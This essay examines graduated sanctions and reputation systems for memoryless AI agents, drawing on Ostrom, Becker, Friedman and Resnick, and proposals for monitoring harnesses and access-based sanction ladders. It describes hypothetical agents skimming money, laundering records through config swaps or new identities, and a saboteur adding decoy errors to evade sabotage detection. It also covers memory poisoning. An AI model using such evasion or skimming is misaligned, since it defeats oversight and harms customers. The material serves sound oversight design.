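# Graduated sanctions for AI agents that do not remember being punished

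## What graduated sanctions are, and what an agent without memory is

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and grow with repeated or more serious breaches of a rule. Many online services use them, for example by giving an abusive user a warning, then a rate limit (a cap on how many requests the service will accept), then a suspension, and finally a ban. A series of steps like this is a sanction ladder.

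The ladder of sanctions assumes that the offender remembers earlier punishments. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions and calling other software, and it often has no such memory. Many agents begin each session with no trace of the last one, and whoever runs them can copy or replace them at almost no cost. An agent warned on Monday can be back at work on Tuesday under the same name, with no memory of the warning. Some proposals for dealing with this give up punishment after the fact, while others keep the ladder but enforce it by restricting access. Others would punish the people who run the agent, rely on its inability to tell a test from the real task, or require it to post a deposit.

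### Ostrom's villages and canals

The best-known case for grading penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied common-pool resources, which many people share and overuse can ruin, such as pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared commons that had lasted for generations and derived a set of design principles from them. The fifth is that other users, or officials who answer to them, are likely to punish people who break the rules with graduated sanctions that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. She found the first penalties in these systems surprisingly low.

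Her clearest example of graduated sanctions is a group of Japanese villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied. The villages held mountain land in common and opened it only during fixed periods. Detectives who patrolled the land dealt quietly with an occasional intruder by demanding cash and sake. The village kept the illegal harvest, and the intruder had to pay a fine to get his tools and horse back. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offence, the offender's past conduct and how readily he made amends. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a text from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that uses the same fieldwork, describes the ostracism as graduated too. Villagers broke off social contact first, and economic relations only if the offender showed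 no remorse.

Graduated sanctions start low partly because people break rules by mistake or under pressure. In the simplest game-theory models of cooperation, the only way to punish a breach is to stop cooperating, and FAO points out that frequent mistakes can then bring down the whole arrangement. A village needs milder responses, such as an enquiry or a warning. Ostrom retells how a detective in the village of Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, in the closed commons cutting poles for their vegetable trellises. They believed that the headman had set the opening day too late to save their crops. Their fine was a donation to the village school. Ostrom argues that a heavy fine in such a case may cause resentment and make the person less willing to comply later.

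Light penalties also let a community identify persistent offenders before it uses heavy ones. Ostrom had unusually good data on this from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district whose surviving books of fines list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. About two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appear in the book again. Of the repeat offenders, 41% had two entries and 12% had more than five, so those with more than five made up roughly 4% of everyone fined. One quarrelsome irrigator faced 13 accusations in 1486. Ostrom expects monitors to raise the penalty for people like him, partly to stop them and partly to deter others.

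The third reason is that offenders have room to learn. An irrigator caught by a guard finds out that the guards are watching and would probably catch a neighbour who tried the same thing, which makes it safer to keep following the rules. A small fine can be enough to teach this. Castellón's rules authorised high fines, but the guards charged a few pennies at most. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households had some 25 chances each to steal water in a year, against about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.008. She considers that rate remarkably low even if the true figure was four times higher. We cannot tell from the books of fines whether the one-time offenders had learned something or would hardly ever have stolen anyway.

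### How the principle has fared since

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 91 later studies and 77 individual cases. Only 36 of the cases gave enough information to judge both the sanctions and the outcome. Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 13 managed their resource successfully. Of the 16 without, 4 did. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.019). The reviewers call the principle moderately well supported, with much weaker support than the principle that monitors should answer to the users. This is only an association, and communities that already work well may find graduated sanctions easier to run. Writing the sanctions into the rules is also not enough. In one study that Cox and colleagues cite, three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all did so, but only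 the successful one applied them strictly. Some critics doubt that close-knit groups need sanctions at all. An account of water management in western Zimbabwe describes villagers who preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus.

Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence of cause and effect. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) had participants play a common-pool resource game under either graduated or strict penalties. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when players choose the kind themselves than when it is imposed.

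Historical evidence suggests that commons can last without written graduated sanctions. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some of which cover several centuries. Graduated sanctions had a share of 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish and none in the English, and more than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no sanction at all. However, the archives preserve only formal rules, and practice could differ greatly from them. Someone who read Castellón's ordinances but not its book of fines would wrongly conclude that it punished harshly. Overall, the evidence suggests that graduated penalties help human groups in many settings, but that some groups do without them.

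### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard account of deterrence. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats offending as an ordinary choice, in which a person weighs the gain against the likelihood and size of the punishment. Let g be the gain from a breach, p the chance of detection and punishment, and f the penalty, in the same units as g. For someone indifferent to risk, the breach is worth g − p × f on average. The penalty deters when

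p × f > g.

If the enforcer also takes back the gain, as the Japanese villages did with contraband, the offender keeps g only when nobody notices. The condition then loosens to p × f > (1 − p) × g.

This arithmetic gives no reason to start with a mild penalty. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected loss as a one-in-two chance of losing 200. The reasons for starting low involve mistakes, information and learning, which the inequality leaves out. The penalty f should also include more than the fine. In Castellón, a fine of a few pennies, at any realistic chance of detection, can hardly have outweighed the value of water in a dry week. Much of the penalty was probably the humiliation and the damage to a farmer's reputation for reliability, and reputational damage deters only those whose reputation follows them.

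The condition does not include past punishment, since p and f are both expectations about what will happen next. Memory matters because it corrects those expectations, and because under graduated sanctions f depends on the number of earlier offences. For example, an 1806 rule from the Dutch common of Raalterwoold, which De Moor and colleagues reprint, set the fine for collecting manure at 2 gulden for a first offence, 6 for a second and 12 for every one after that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manure was worth 1 gulden and an offender had a one-in-four chance of being caught.

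| Offence | Fine | Expected penalty | Gain | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 gulden | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |
| Second | 6 gulden | 1.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Third and later | 12 gulden | 3.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

A villager who knows his own record may collect manure until he is first fined, then stop. If he expects to farm there for years, he may not even start, since one conviction triples the fine for the next offence. An offender who always believes his record is clean calculates an expected penalty of half a gulden every time and goes on collecting, even when the scribe charges him 12. The higher fines cost him money but never influence his decisions. If somebody reads him his record each time before he sets out, the higher fines can deter him again, even though his memory has not improved.

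"Punishment" can therefore refer to three different things. Specific deterrence is the effect of an offender's past punishment on its later behavior. General deterrence restrains anyone who knows that a breach would bring a penalty, even if nobody has ever received one. Containment, which criminologists call incapacitation, limits the harm an agent can do by restricting its access, regardless of the agent's information or goals. For example, banishing a villager stops him from cutting the grass even if he forgets why he was banished.

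Only specific deterrence requires the offender to remember being punished, or to have some substitute for that memory. General deterrence can work even if the agent read the rule only a moment before acting. Containment requires nothing of the offender, but somebody has to recognise the offender when it returns, which is hard if it can easily take on a new identity.

### What a language-model agent keeps

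A language model's weights are numbers learned in training, and ordinary use does not change them. They store whatever the model has learned about laws, fines and how enforcers generally behave. A penalty in one session changes the weights only if the developer later trains the model on that episode. Many sessions also typically run on the same weights at once, and a warning given in one does not reach the others.

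An agent gets its knowledge of the current case from its context, the text the model processes when it acts. This text contains the agent's instructions, the task, and the results of its tool calls. The agent can take account of a warning from earlier in the same session because the warning is still in the context. The software clears the context when the session ends.

Some agents have a third store, an external memory of files, notes or database entries from which software copies material into the next context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys this design and its problems. An attacker can plant a false entry during an ordinary interaction, and it may take effect long after the attacker has left. An old summary can override fresh evidence because the retrieval software ranks it higher. Condensing the notes can delete the exact date or identifier that a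 later action needs. Each of these problems would damage a record of penalties. A planted entry could record a pardon that was never given, and a summary could lose count of the offences. Most simply, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or stop it) could delete the note about last week's suspension.

As of 2026, according to Ding and colleagues, developers still usually build, deploy and evaluate agents as episodic systems that take a task, finish it and reset. They contrast these with always-on agents, whose behaviour depends on stored state, such as a coding assistant that keeps track of a project's conventions for weeks or a support agent that carries a customer's case from one session to the next. Their survey covers 435 works and finds more effort going into storing and retrieving state than into governing or deleting it. This measures research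 interest, not the share of agents in use that have memory. Such memory is no longer rare, but a designer cannot assume that an agent has it.

Statelessness is a matter of degree. Strictly, a stateless agent carries nothing from one session to the next unless outside software supplies it, so what the agent knows about earlier sessions depends on that software. A coding assistant may have a record of how its user likes files named but no record of the platform that suspended it. Another agent may have no memory of its own but receive a platform's note at the start of every session that it has two breaches on file.

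Human communities also used aids to memory. Castellón kept a book of fines. In the Japanese villages, FAO reports, a person under ostracism might have to wear a flashy red belt or unmatched socks so that the neighbours would remember to shun him. These aids helped the people doing the punishing, because the offender could be relied on to remember. With a stateless agent, the enforcer needs a reputation record, which is a history of conduct stored outside the agent and tied to an identifier, and the agent also needs the relevant part of that history in its context before it acts.

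Anyone who designs a sanction for such an agent has three questions to answer. First, does the agent know the rule when it acts, including the likely penalty and its own place on the ladder? Second, does the prospect of a loss change what it does? Becker could assume this of people and money, but a language model has no money of its own, and only experiments can show whether the threat of a fine alters its conduct. Third, does the loss reach the agent or anyone else who makes decisions? A fine on an account that nobody checks changes no decision, but a fine charged to the operator reaches someone who can remember it and can alter or stop the agent.

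## The case for giving up punishment after the fact

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that punishing a language-model agent after a breach cannot work because there is no lasting offender to punish. They want platforms and regulators to stop rating and punishing agents, and instead to constrain and watch them while they act. The paper, presented at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in June 2026, is conceptual and draws on other people's experiments rather than its own.

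The argument is against reputation systems, such as seller ratings and credit scores, in which a record of past conduct affects how strangers treat someone. Several projects now build such systems for agents, some under the label "Know Your Agent", after the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks run. A sanction ladder also needs such a record, since a platform can give an agent its third penalty only if it can find the first two and connect them to the right agent. If the argument against reputation holds, a sanction ladder won't work either.

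### Eight conditions and four features

In this account, a reputation record helps strangers judge what to expect from a person and gives that person a reason to behave, because a bad record loses him business. An Uber driver whose rating falls below the company's threshold can lose access to the app. Hu and colleagues draw on evolutionary biology, game theory and economics to list eight conditions for this to work, then name four features of language-model agents that undermine those conditions.

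| Condition | What reputation requires | Features of agents that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party is still the same one when others consult the rating | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Swappable parts, switchable personas |
| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | Swappable parts, switchable personas |
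| Memory | Both the offender and the community retain what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Swappable parts, switchable personas |
| Sanction sensitivity | Losing reputation hurts enough to change behaviour | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive, so offenders keep the old one | Swappable parts, free copying |
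| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust their own conduct | Detachable memory, free copying |

Observability has an exact threshold. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied indirect reciprocity, in which people help someone because onlookers will later help them in return. Such cooperation can last only if

q > c/b,

where q is the chance of knowing the other party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person helped. If help costs 1 and is worth 4, people need to know whom they are dealing with more than a quarter of the time. An accurate rating of a system that the operator has since replaced gives no such knowledge. Swapping parts can therefore push q below the threshold even when every agent has a rating.

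An agent's parts include the model's weights, a prompt with its instructions, the tools it may use, an outside memory and the software that connects them. The operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. Hu and colleagues distinguish the container, such as a registered name or a wallet address, from the configuration, the set of parts that produces the behaviour. They object that identity schemes attach an agent's record to the container. For example, the ERC-8004 standard on the Ethereum blockchain ties an agent's reputation to a wallet address, even though the operator can change everything behind that address.

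A language model can switch personas while its parts stay the same, and its conduct varies with the persona. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. In another, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained persona about seven times as fast.

Detachable memory means that the agent has no lasting memory and that any notes it keeps are easy to tamper with. One attack planted false memories with 98.2% success just by sending the agent queries. The authors give the example of a "virtual jail". If the agent is told in its context that it has been punished, it may produce remorseful text and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the software clears the context. Finally, free copying lets an operator run thousands of identical instances and delete any of them.

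Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate. Their title compares agents with people who have dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have tried holding each personality responsible, treating the personalities as symptoms, and holding the body responsible, but have never settled on one. The comparison adds less than Hu and colleagues claim. Holding the body responsible has an obvious counterpart for agents, holding the operator responsible, and the four features would matter just as much without the analogy.

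### How one agent escapes its record

Suppose a small firm runs an agent called Porter, which books freight for customers on an online marketplace. Porter has completed 2,000 bookings and has a rating of 4.9 out of 5. The marketplace gives a warning for a first breach, a week's suspension for a second and a ban for a third.

The firm replaces Porter's model with a cheaper one and rewrites the prompt to favour carriers that pay a commission. Customers now deal with a different system under the same name and the same 4.9. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering. It requires no bad intent, because cloud providers routinely update the models behind their services without notice. If the firm instead repairs the prompt after a breach, the suspension penalises a well-behaved system that would no longer commit that breach.

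Suppose customers complain and Porter is one breach away from a ban. The firm registers the same system under a new name, with an empty record, and takes bookings again within minutes. This is clean-slate laundering, which Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call whitewashing in their overview of reputation systems. It does the most damage to a sanction ladder, because the firm can make every offence count as a first offence.

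A competitor could also send the original Porter thousands of requests, train a model to imitate its answers, and add an instruction to skim a little money from each booking. The copy has no rating, but customers who recognise Porter's manner may trust it. Hu and colleagues call this fork laundering and rely on a 2016 demonstration that outsiders could copy machine-learning models through their public interfaces. It seems a smaller threat than the others, because on a marketplace that displays ratings, resembling a trusted agent is worth much less than having its rating.

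A rating can mislead customers even if the agent keeps its name and parts. An agent could complete many small jobs honestly in a few hours and then cheat on a large one, whereas a human seller would need months to build the same record. Hu and colleagues worry that high scores will encourage people to delegate more important tasks than they otherwise would. They also expect scores to draw attention away from operators, whom a regulator could reach.

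### What free names cost a community

People were changing names to escape bad records long before language models. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999; journal version 2001) calculated how much this harms a community. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more that round by defecting. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

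If α is 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average. When names are fixed, the others can punish an offender by defecting against him in the next round. He then gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. He has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game, so his expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the 1 he gained by defecting. If names are free, he comes back as a newcomer and his partners cooperate with him, so he can defect every time without being punished.

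The community can deter him again by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, but veterans sometimes defect against newcomers. When veterans are collecting dues, an offender with a new name is worse off than if he had kept his old one:

- If he meets a veteran, which happens nine times in ten, he loses 2.
- If he meets another newcomer, he loses 1, because as a veteran he could have collected dues himself.

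The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that he stays in the game gives 1.71. Since this is more than the gain of 1, veterans need to collect dues in only about 58% of rounds (1/1.71).

With a large population and few mistakes, the average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α),

against 1 for full cooperation. Here it is about 0.95, so free names cost the community roughly 5% of what it could have had. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better when the community is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, players could keep up full cooperation by threatening that everyone will defect forever after a single breach. With them, one slip of the keyboard would end cooperation for good.

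Friedman and Resnick ask how much cooperation positive reputations alone can sustain when participants can freely change their names, and their answer is "quite a lot". Hu and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as proof that cooperation collapses under those conditions. Negative reputations fail, because nobody keeps a name that is worth less than a new one. This limits how severe graduated sanctions can be, since no penalty attached to a name can leave an offender worse off than starting again as a newcomer.

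The loss from free names grows with turnover, rising to 14% if players stay for four rounds on average. By the same formula, once the average stay falls below about 2.6 rounds, even collecting dues in every round no longer deters defection. An agent that exists for a single job would stay for far less than that. However, if the operator stays in the market and customers know who it is, we can treat the operator as the player and the calculation works again.

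A community can also charge for names. As with deposits, the difficulty is that people differ in how much they mind losing money. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players value each unit of money at a hundredth of what poor players do. The fee has to be at least 100 to offset a rich player's gain of 1 from defecting. A poor player earns at most 10 during an average stay, so he would never join.

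Their preferred solution is to give each person one name per community, which cannot be replaced. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the new name without seeing it, so that nobody can connect the two. Players then distrust anyone without such a name, which restores almost full cooperation. The scheme depends on the intermediary being able to check a real person's identity, so for AI agents it would probably have to issue names to their operators.

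### What the Sybil theorem rules out

An operator can also use new names to inflate a good record, for instance by creating many fake (Sybil) identities that praise one another. A reputation function scores each member of a network based on who trusts whom. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the members changes nothing. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, is symmetric. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function can stop an attacker from using fake identities to improve its rank, except trivial functions such as one that scores everyone the same. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single extra identity is enough.

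Suppose twenty agents have rated one another, and the operator of a low-ranked agent creates twenty fakes that rate one another in the same pattern. Apart from the names, the two halves of the network are now identical, so a symmetric function must give the top agent's fake counterpart the same score as the top agent.

A community can avoid the theorem by choosing some identities to trust in advance, called seeds, and scoring everyone else by how trust reaches them from the seeds. The function is then no longer symmetric, because the scores depend on which identities are the seeds. One such method, max-flow, treats each trust link as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores an agent by the largest amount that can flow to it from the seed. However highly the fakes rate one another, the flow that reaches them is limited by the links that honest members have given the attacker. Traupman describes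 max-flow as a non-symmetric defence of this kind. According to Loiseau, an algorithm called PathRank also prevents the fakes from overtaking honest members in the ranking.

These protections apply to each fake identity separately. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can still profit under max-flow by adding up small gains. If honest agents trust the attacker up to a value of 5, each of 1,000 fakes can reach a score of 5, for a total of 5,000. The attacker's profit grows without limit as it adds more fakes. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims for a system that tolerates Sybil identities instead of excluding them altogether.

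Hu and colleagues claim at one point that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, but the theorem supports only the narrower claim they make elsewhere, about systems that treat agents symmetrically and let them create identities easily. A marketplace that checks operators before admitting their agents can serve as a seed. The theorem applies to open registries where anyone can join and every rating counts equally. It is irrelevant to config-swap laundering, because no scoring rule would detect that the firm had changed Porter's model.

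### Four purposes of punishment

Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Hu and colleagues consider four justifications for punishment and reject all of them for agents:

- **Deterrence** requires lasting expectations of punishment, and an agent carries none from one session to the next.
- **Retribution** requires an offender that can suffer.
- **Incapacitation**, or containment, requires the offender to stay away, but an operator can start an identical copy within seconds.
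- **Rehabilitation** requires moral growth, and retraining is a technical process that the operator carries out.

They add that agents cannot learn from one another's punishments, because each works within its own context.

They cite a survey by Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, which had 3,315 participants in its main study and 244 in a replication. Participants in the main study read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the human. But participants doubted that punishing a machine would achieve much, rating its value as retribution at −0.89 and as deterrence at −0.75 on a five-point scale centred on zero. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which would leave nothing to confiscate.

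Respondents were more hopeful about reform, which they rated at +0.55. Hu and colleagues do not mention this result, which goes against what they say about rehabilitation. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) likens the kind of reform respondents had in mind to conditioning a model through feedback. The survey measured public opinion before language-model agents came into use, so it cannot show whether punishing them works. Its question about deterrence covered only whether the punished machine would offend again. Lima and colleagues leave the effect on others to future research.

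The argument about deterrence is sound for specific deterrence, but general deterrence does not require memory. Suppose Porter's context states at the start of every session that the marketplace audits one booking in five and bans agents that skim. Porter then has the relevant information before it acts, even if it remembers no earlier notice. Hu and colleagues accept that emotional wording in the context reliably shifts a model's behaviour, but object that the effect ends with the session. A marketplace can supply the notice again in the next session. It can also include news of other agents' punishments, which would serve the purpose that gossip serves in a village.

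The main difficulty is the operator, which usually controls the context and can remove a notice that costs it money. At least some evidence suggests that the models themselves respond to reputation. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents form reputations through direct encounters and gossip. In three simulated scenarios, the agents regulated their own behaviour, chose reputable partners and avoided a collapse of cooperation.

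Hu and colleagues reply that RepuNet kept identities and configurations stable and faced no attackers, which is a good reason not to expect the same result on the open internet. But the agents in those simulations were language models too, which suggests that the main obstacle is how easily agents can be swapped and copied, not that language models are inherently indifferent to reputation.

Containment fails only if access is easy to regain. Deleting Porter achieves little when the firm can restart it. But if the marketplace also cancels the credential that Porter needs to make bookings, the restarted copy will need a new one. The firm can get one immediately if the marketplace asks only for an email address, but perhaps not if it checks company registrations. Hu and colleagues also need containment to work, since their proposal includes restricting, quarantining and terminating agents.

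The case against rehabilitation depends on defining it as moral growth. A marketplace that wants honest bookings will be satisfied if the firm corrects the faulty prompt. It is fair to call this repair, but a penalty may persuade the firm to do it. Retribution is harder to defend if agents cannot suffer. But graduated sanctions lose little without it, because none of Ostrom's reasons for starting with light penalties depends on giving offenders what they deserve.

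### Corporations, safer models and continual learning

Corporations look like a counterexample because they have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that a corporation's reputation works through people: shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But this also suggests that reputation can work for agents, as long as the operator loses business when its agent's rating falls. Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators, but they expect operators to become harder to find as agents start other agents. Their argument is therefore much stronger for that future than for most commercial agents now.

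Another objection is that models are becoming safer and more consistent. Hu and colleagues respond that good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration, and that better training does not address swapped parts, detachable memory or copying. This is convincing in Porter's case, because a safe model protects nobody once the firm replaces it. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. This does less damage to the case for reputation than it seems to, because a rating only has to predict typical conduct reasonably well, and the existence of a bad prompt does not show how often an agent will meet it. Hu and colleagues do not estimate how much drift a rating can absorb and still be useful.

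Future models might also keep learning while in use, so a penalty could have a lasting effect. Hu and colleagues accept that this would partly solve the memory problem but expect it to make past behaviour a worse guide to future behaviour. This is a real trade-off, but it applies to people too, since we expect punishment to change someone and still expect to recognise his character afterwards. Copying is the more serious problem, because an operator could save the model before the penalty and restore that version later.

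### A harness instead of a penalty

Hu and colleagues propose replacing punishment with a harness, which limits and monitors an agent while it acts. The harness would combine configuration binding, live monitoring and automatic intervention.

Configuration binding uses cryptography to link an agent's identity to its exact parts. One way is to compute a digital fingerprint from the model, prompt, tools and memory, so that changing any of them changes the fingerprint. When the firm installs the cheaper model, the marketplace would notice the new fingerprint, reset Porter's rating and evaluate the agent again. If the firm doesn't want to reveal its prompt, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it.

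Live monitoring compares what an agent does with a declared specification, such as a rule that Porter must book the cheapest suitable carrier. It also checks for sudden changes in the agent's usual behaviour. If Porter departs from the specification, software restricts, quarantines or terminates it without waiting for customers to complain.

Binding directly addresses config-swap laundering, but it could make an agent's record even easier to clear. If every change resets the record, a firm whose agent has two breaches could erase them by altering one word of the prompt. A new evaluation might catch an agent that is still misbehaving, but sanctions would restart at the first step. The marketplace could prevent this by keeping the breaches on the firm's file, but that would bring back a reputation record, attached to the firm instead of the agent.

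Hu and colleagues say they have not solved what they call the granularity problem, which is how finely to define a configuration. An agent with memory changes after every booking, so strict binding would require constant evaluation, but loose binding could miss a harmful edit. They write that an identity reflecting every change in real time is "not realistically achievable". They also expect an arms race over behavioural fingerprints as operators learn to imitate an approved pattern. Insurers have no actuarial models for such agents yet, and nobody has studied how the parts of the harness would work together. Hu and colleagues describe their proposal as a change of approach, not a finished design.

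They also respond to the concern that a harness is surveillance. They argue that agents have no privacy interests in the relevant sense, and that monitors would check compliance with the specification, not the content of people's interactions. The second point is doubtful, because it is hard to see how a monitor could tell whether Porter had chosen the cheapest suitable carrier without reading the customer's order.

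A harness can also intervene too harshly. Software that terminates an agent at the first deviation would leave no room for the leniency that the village of Hirano showed its pole-cutters. A marketplace could avoid this by starting with restriction and moving up to quarantine, then termination, only if the breaches continue.

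## The case for keeping the ladder and enforcing it through access

A marketplace could keep its sanction ladder even if Porter, the freight agent, forgets every penalty. The marketplace's software would record breaches and act on them, for example by refusing Porter's bookings during a suspension. In *Deliberative Curation*, Steven Johnson (2026) designs a ladder of this kind for knowledge bases that AI agents write and review together. Like Hu and colleagues, he starts from the problem that agents forget, but he argues that the platform should enforce sanctions by controlling access, so that they work whether or not the agent learns from them.

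### Standing that anyone can look up

In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled trade at the medieval Champagne fairs, where merchants often dealt with strangers. In their model, merchants have no experience of one another and rely on a public record kept by a private judge. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the other party has ignored an earlier judgment. If that party then cheats him, he can claim damages only if he made the enquiry first. A cheat who refuses to pay damages goes on the record and loses later deals. Without the rule about enquiries, merchants would save the fee and nobody would consult the record.

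Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a simple label on each player can also sustain cooperation among strangers, and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite developed a similar idea in 1995. Players see their partner's current label but not the history behind it, and a fixed rule updates the label after each meeting.

The game from Friedman and Resnick shows how a label can support graduated penalties. A player earns 1 per round by cooperating, gains an extra 1 by defecting, and has a 0.9 chance of staying for another round. Suppose a platform labels an offender "suspended" and he earns nothing until the label expires. He loses 0.9 on average from a one-round suspension, which is too little to deter him. Two rounds are enough, because he loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Deterring a breach that gained him 5 would take eight rounds. He loses only 9 on average even from a permanent ban, so no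 suspension can deter a breach worth more than that.

This calculation requires no memory, since even a stateless agent can read the rule and its current label in its context. But the player also needs future interactions to lose, which are harder to provide. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies players who have one interaction when young and one when old, with a one-bit record linking the two, so a bad record can hurt a young player later. An old player has no later interaction for the record to affect. An agent created for a single job is in the same position, although its operator may not be.

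The platform also has to keep the agent's record itself, because an operator that controlled it could leave out suspensions. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies players with the same choice, who decide which signals about their past actions to disclose. Those who expect to stay for an intermediate length of time can sustain some cooperation in some games, but none when their actions are complements, meaning that cooperating is more attractive if the partner cooperates too.

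### Johnson's ladder

In Johnson's design, agents submit pieces of knowledge, which other agents can object to, discuss and vote on. A separate program carries out every decision but cannot vote or contribute. It identifies each agent by its API key, a code that software sends to use a service. The platform can add entries to an agent's history of votes, contributions and sanctions, but nobody can remove them.

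The ladder starts with warnings, then moves to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally a ban. More serious breaches count for more, so bad content has a low weight, while coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system have high weights. Only recent breaches count towards the next step, so an agent that makes occasional errors has a chance to stay off the ladder.

Agents and operators can look up the rules and an agent's standing at any time in machine-readable form, so Johnson does not accept ignorance of a sanction as a defence. A stateless agent could check its standing at the start of every session, but only if the operator has told it to or built the check into its software. A platform could avoid relying on the operator for this by including the agent's standing in every reply it sends to the agent. At the higher steps, the platform also notifies the operator, who can pause the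 agent, fix it and put it back to work.

Other platforms would need a common vocabulary to understand such a record. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes one, with labels for agents that are sandboxed (working with reduced permissions), quarantined, under review or in violation of a policy. The labels are optional, and the agent, its operator or a safety filter may set them. This is useful for reporting faults, but a platform can hardly rely on an agent to report its own ban.

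Johnson argues that this ladder deters agents that can be deterred and limits the harm from those that can't. An agent with memory, or an attentive operator, can see that the agent will lose access if it commits another breach. If the agent forgets and the operator ignores the notices, a rate limit still slows the harm and a suspension removes the privileges that made it possible. The platform therefore doesn't need to know in advance which kind of agent it is dealing with. However, his simulation never triggered the ladder, so both effects remain untested.

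The two aims conflict. If an agent will never respond to a warning, every step before the ban gives it more time to do harm, and a platform interested only in containment would ban it at once. Starting with a mild sanction is justified only if enough agents and operators respond to it or broke the rule by mistake.

Johnson also gives newcomers less access from the start. Their votes have the minimum weight, they cannot review or dispute other agents' work, and their contributions go into a queue for closer scrutiny. Newcomers earn more rights by building a record of accepted work. These limits resemble the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that the platform imposes them automatically.

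A ladder like this applies only to conduct that the rules forbid. Johnson acknowledges that it cannot catch an agent that follows every procedure but submits a plausible falsehood with invented sources. He describes a similar limit for agents that break no rule but bias the outcome by choosing when to take part.

### Telling a fault from sabotage

An agent with faulty software may break rules by submitting the same item twice, sending badly formatted files or voting at random. Johnson would quarantine such an agent by giving its votes less weight and moving its contributions to a low-priority queue, without adding to its count of breaches. An operator who reports the fault can start the quarantine directly. If nobody has repaired the agent when the quarantine ends, it moves to the ordinary ladder, since otherwise it could waste reviewers' time indefinitely. The platform can also correct a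 penalty if it discovers the fault later.

Johnson uses the pattern of errors to separate faults from sabotage. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while a systematic bias related to the quality of the contributions suggests intent. Suppose two agents each review ten good and ten bad contributions, and each makes six mistakes. The first rejects three good contributions and accepts three bad ones. The second makes all six mistakes by accepting bad ones. If six mistakes fell at random among the twenty contributions, all six would land on bad ones only about once in 185 cases. The platform would quarantine the first agent and put the second on the ladder.

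A saboteur could evade this rule by adding mistakes of the opposite kind until its errors looked random. The rule could also wrongly flag an honest model that is too lenient, because that model and every copy of it would make the same errors as the second agent. Johnson leaves a formal method of classification to later work.

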